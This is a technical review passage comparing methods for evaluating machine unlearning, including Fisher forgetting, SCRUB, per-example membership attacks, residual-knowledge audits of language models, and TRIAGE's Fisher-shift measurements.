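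With Amnesiac Unlearning, the score rose as Becker and Liebig deleted more images, and lower scores went with more successful membership attacks. They had expected the opposite in every case. They suggest that the score may suit only methods that move the weights towards the retrained model, but an owner without a retrained model cannot easily check this. They also recommend measuring accuracy on the retain set separately, which immediately reveals the damage here.

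### Fisher forgetting against a rival

Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, introduced SCRUB, a competing method that trains a copy of the network to disagree with the original on the forget set and agree with it on the retain set. They repeated the 2020 experiments with the same two types of pre-trained network and three seeds per test. They tuned SCRUB for each experiment but ran Fisher forgetting from its public code, so the comparison may favour SCRUB.

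The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for Fisher forgetting, with the retrained model first in each pair. The tests with 25 images used only five classes and 100 training images per class.

| Request | Network | Test error (%) | Forget-set error (%) | Retain-set error after Fisher forgetting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 images | ResNet | 17.4 / 21.2 | 29.7 / 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 100 images | All-CNN | 16.5 / 21.4 | 25.7 / 13.0 | 4.0 |
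| 25 images | ResNet | 24.9 / 31.6 | 28.8 / 4.8 | 14.0 |
| 25 images | All-CNN | 24.4 / 42.6 | 28.8 / 15.2 | 31.8 |
| Whole class | ResNet | 14.7 / 26.4 | 100 / 100 | 2.5 |
| Whole class | All-CNN | 14.0 / 27.4 | 100 / 99 | 3.7 |

When 100 images were to be forgotten, Fisher forgetting lowered test accuracy about as much as in its inventors' experiments but removed less. In both tests with 25 images, it reduced accuracy more on the retained images than on the deleted ones. In the same two tests, the NTK method kept test error within half a percentage point of the retrained model's, and its error on the deleted images was 22.4% and 13.6%.

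Deleting a whole class cost 12 to 13 points of test accuracy, compared with about three in 2020. (The test sets appear to leave out the deleted class. In the matching test on faces, a ResNet altered by Fisher forgetting misclassified every deleted photograph but had a test error of only 3.3%.)

Fisher forgetting also took 6 to 14 times as long as the retraining it was meant to avoid. SCRUB took between an eighth and a half of the retraining time. The bottleneck in Fisher forgetting is probably computing the Fisher diagonal, which requires squaring each example's gradient separately, so a program cannot simply add up the gradients for a whole batch first.

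Kurmanji and colleagues also ran a test that is harder to pass by damaging the network. They swapped the labels of 50 images from each of two classes, trained a network on the result, and then asked each method to forget the 100 mislabelled images. If a method works, the network should stop confusing the two classes on new images. The original ResNet mistook one class for the other on 92 of 200 test images. The count fell to 79 after Fisher forgetting, 52 after the NTK method, 20 after SCRUB and 18 after retraining. Fisher forgetting left most of the bad labels' influence in place, even though it made the network misclassify 21% of the retained images.

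These comparisons are now mainly of historical interest because they cover the 2020 noise method on small classifiers and provide little evidence about newer Fisher-based updates such as K-FADE.

Whether SCRUB succeeded depended on the test. When it was used to make a ResNet forget 100 images, the error on those images rose to 72%, compared with 29% after retraining. That would be a success if the goal were never to repeat the deleted labels, but it was a failure for privacy because a membership attack was right 78% of the time, up from 65% before unlearning. Kurmanji and colleagues therefore added a step that restores the earlier version of the network whose forget-set error is closest to its error on unseen images of the same class. This lowered the attack's accuracy to 59%, compared with 54% for the retrained network. They did not include Fisher forgetting in their membership tests.

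### A separate attack for every image

An ordinary membership attack applies one rule to all images, such as labeling an image as training data if the network is more than 95% confident about it, even though some images are harder than others. Suppose networks that never saw a blurry photograph are about 60% confident on it, while networks that learned and then unlearned it are about 80% confident. The 95% cut-off misses this difference, but an attacker who knows how confident each kind of network tends to be on this photograph can use it.

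Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, built such an attack. They trained 256 ResNet-18 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and applied each unlearning method to 40 forget sets per network, each containing 200 images of one class. This produced 10,240 altered networks per method. For every image, they fitted one bell curve to the confidence of networks that had unlearned it and another to the confidence of networks that had never trained on it. The attack checks which curve better fits the attacked network's confidence on that image.

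Before unlearning, both the ordinary and the tailored attack were right more than 78% of the time. After the two best methods, SCRUB and one that encourages sparse weights, the ordinary attack was right less than 55% of the time, which looks close to guessing. The tailored attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large, so if the ordinary attack were right 54% of the time, the tailored one would be right 58% to 62% of the time. The two attacks ranked the methods in a similar order, so an attack that takes less compute may still be useful for choosing between methods, even if it understates what remains.

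The average also hides large differences between images. Every method made some deleted images easier to identify than before unlearning. One method, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, also made the attack more successful on nearly 70% of the retained images.

Hayes and colleagues repeated the test on PaLM 2 S, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 invented ones: 100 random strings, 100 private facts about fictional people and 100 false answers. They then tried to remove one group at a time. On the private facts and false answers, the tailored attack was still right about 80% of the time or more.

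The random strings were easier to unlearn. With one method, the attack was least accurate after two passes of unlearning, but it regained its original accuracy by the tenth because the strings had become so improbable that they stood out. No single stopping time suits every example, because examples reach the right point at different times. Hayes and colleagues tried leaving out each string once its probability had fallen far enough, but training on the other strings often pushed it down further, and the attack was still right more than 75% of the time.

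None of the seven methods in the image tests uses Fisher information or adds noise to the weights, but the test design would suit Fisher forgetting well. Both bell curves come from networks that have gone through unlearning, so general damage from noise would affect both. The attacker could use only differences that depend on whether the network had trained on the image.

### Reading the internal layers

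*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* distinguishes whether an observer can tell that an example was in the training data from whether unlearning has removed it from the model. Membership tests tend to merge these two questions. To answer the second, some researchers look for deleted information in the model's internal layers.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, did this for language models. They cite Jeon and colleagues' *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* (2025) for the objection that output tests often confuse deletion with a general loss of performance. Their own audit feeds the same text to the model before and after unlearning and records the activity in the final hidden layer. Let Y be 1 if the text belongs to the forget set and 0 otherwise, and let B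 and U be the recorded activity before and after. The information that the original model carries about Y splits into two parts:

I(Y; B) = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge.

Residual knowledge is the information about Y that both B and U contain, and unlearned knowledge is the part found only in B. To estimate the residual part, Goel and colleagues train two simple classifiers, one on B and one on U, to predict Y while giving the same answer for each text. The better the classifiers predict Y under that restriction, the more information about Y the models share.

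They tested five methods on TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors, using versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen with seven to nine billion weights. These are the results for Llama.

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
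| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retraining | 1.00 | – | 0.002 |

All five methods would pass TOFU's usual threshold of 0.05 for forget quality, yet gradient ascent left about 200 times as much residual knowledge as retraining. Across the three models, the methods left between 0.07 and 0.45 bits of residual knowledge. Whether a text belongs to the forget set is at most one bit of information. If both answers are equally likely, the best possible classifier would be right at least 70% of the time with 0.41 bits, and at least 54% of the time with 0.08 bits.

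The estimates are imprecise. Every method started from the same Llama model, so unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to the same total, but the totals range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. Small differences between methods therefore mean little. The comparison texts also appear to include questions about retained authors. The original model trained on both the forgotten and the retained authors, so a classifier might partly be recognising the authors rather than a trace of training. The near-zero result for the retrained model counts against that explanation.

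Residual knowledge also helped predict which models would produce their suppressed answers under attack. Goel and colleagues attacked the models in two ways, by fine-tuning them on harmless text and by removing a single direction from their internal activity. Residual knowledge correlated with the attacks' success at 0.45 to 0.71, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a standard membership score. Goel and colleagues did not test any method that uses Fisher information or adds certified noise.

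### Mapping the side effects

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) also uses Fisher information to evaluate unlearning, but adds controls that Becker and Liebig's score lacked. TRIAGE calculates the diagonal of the empirical Fisher before and after unlearning and reports the relative change for three sets of text: the material to forget, related material that the model should keep, and general text from Wikipedia. A well-targeted update should change the Fisher values much more for the first set than for the other two, while general damage should change them for all three.

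Ataee and Triantafillou applied TRIAGE to 12 methods and four language models with 3 to 32 billion weights. The table shows some results for Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The last two columns give the percentage of the original accuracy that each method removed. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a model to prefer one answer over another.

| Method | Fisher shift, forget (%) | Fisher shift, related (%) | Fisher shift, general (%) | Accuracy lost, forget (%) | Accuracy lost, related (%) |
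|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 48.4 | 27.9 |
| NPO | 6.1 | 12.2 | 1.9 | 29.4 | 16.4 |
| DPO | 7.6 | 17.8 | 0.2 | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.2 | 6.9 | 15.3 | 55.1 | 57.4 |
| LoKU with FILA | 14.2 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 58.9 | 59.0 |

RMU was the only one of the 12 methods whose largest effect was on the forget set, and it changed the related material almost as much. Three methods hardly changed the Fisher values or the model's answers. NPO and DPO had their largest effect on the related material, which a comparison with general text alone would not have shown.

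The last row is an independent test of FILA, which uses Fisher information to initialise adapters and is part of Cha and colleagues' wider method, LoKU. TRIAGE classes the method as "globally destructive" in this test. It removed as much accuracy on related questions as on hazardous ones, and perplexity on general text rose about a thousandfold. Perplexity rose far less in Cha and colleagues' own test, which removed only a few passages. WMDP requires removing a whole field of knowledge, so the two results are compatible, but the method doesn't work well for every kind of request.

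Ataee and Triantafillou say that a Fisher shift is evidence of structural change, and that knowledge may have been suppressed or rerouted instead of removed. The shift therefore does not measure forgotten information. Its size is also hard to interpret, since NPO's shift on the forget set was 6% while perplexity rose by a factor of about 10³¹. Across the 12 methods, the difference between the shifts on forget and related material had almost no correlation with the difference between the accuracy losses on the two (−0.13). It is unclear whether DPO's large shift on related material reflects hidden damage or a harmless change.

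The results also depend on the model and the benchmark. RMU had almost no effect on the Fisher values of Qwen3-32B, and on Zephyr-7B it changed related material at least as much as the target. On TOFU, most methods produced shifts near zero on the Llama and Zephyr models. Ataee and Triantafillou point out that such small shifts are ambiguous, because undoing light fine-tuning may need only a small change, but a failed method would also produce little change.

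RMU's results differ widely between tests. It left the least residual knowledge of the five methods in Goel and colleagues' audit and had the best-aimed update in TRIAGE. But after brief further training, the Llama model treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the hazardous questions. The gradient-ascent and LoKU models regained about one point at most, because they had collapsed, not because they had forgotten more thoroughly.

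Test results may also depend on how the tester phrases the prompts, a warning that Ataee and Triantafillou attribute to *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng and colleagues, 2025). TRIAGE has a similar weakness, because its Fisher values depend on the texts used to calculate them.

### What an audit can establish

An audit can prove that a particular model contains information by extracting it, but a failed audit may only have used the wrong method. Hayes and colleagues' own attack, using fitted bell curves, was right 50.1% of the time for one CIFAR-10 image, which looks like perfect forgetting. When they replaced the bell curves with more flexible curves, accuracy on the same image rose to 55.6%.

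The same limitation applies to residual knowledge, for which Goel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. A high value is good evidence that unlearning failed. A value near zero can't certify success, although they suggest it could, because a lower bound of zero is compatible with any amount of remaining information. A more powerful classifier, or one that reads a different layer, might find more.

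A mathematical bound sets an upper limit on what any attack could extract, including attacks not yet invented, but only if its assumptions hold. Certified removal assumes a convex loss, and the block-wise noise method assumes that the owner has not underestimated the distance to the retrained model. A valid bound can also be too loose to be useful, like the 2020 bounds for Fisher forgetting. Hayes and colleagues did not test their tailored attacks on Fisher forgetting, so their results provide no lower limit to compare with those bounds.

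Audits can show that a certificate is false. A certificate with ε = 1 allows an attack to be right at most about 73% of the time. If a tailored attack were right 80% of the time over many runs, either an assumption would have failed or the noise would be too weak. When ε is as large as in the block-wise tests, the certificate rules out almost nothing, so the evidence of forgetting has to come from audits.
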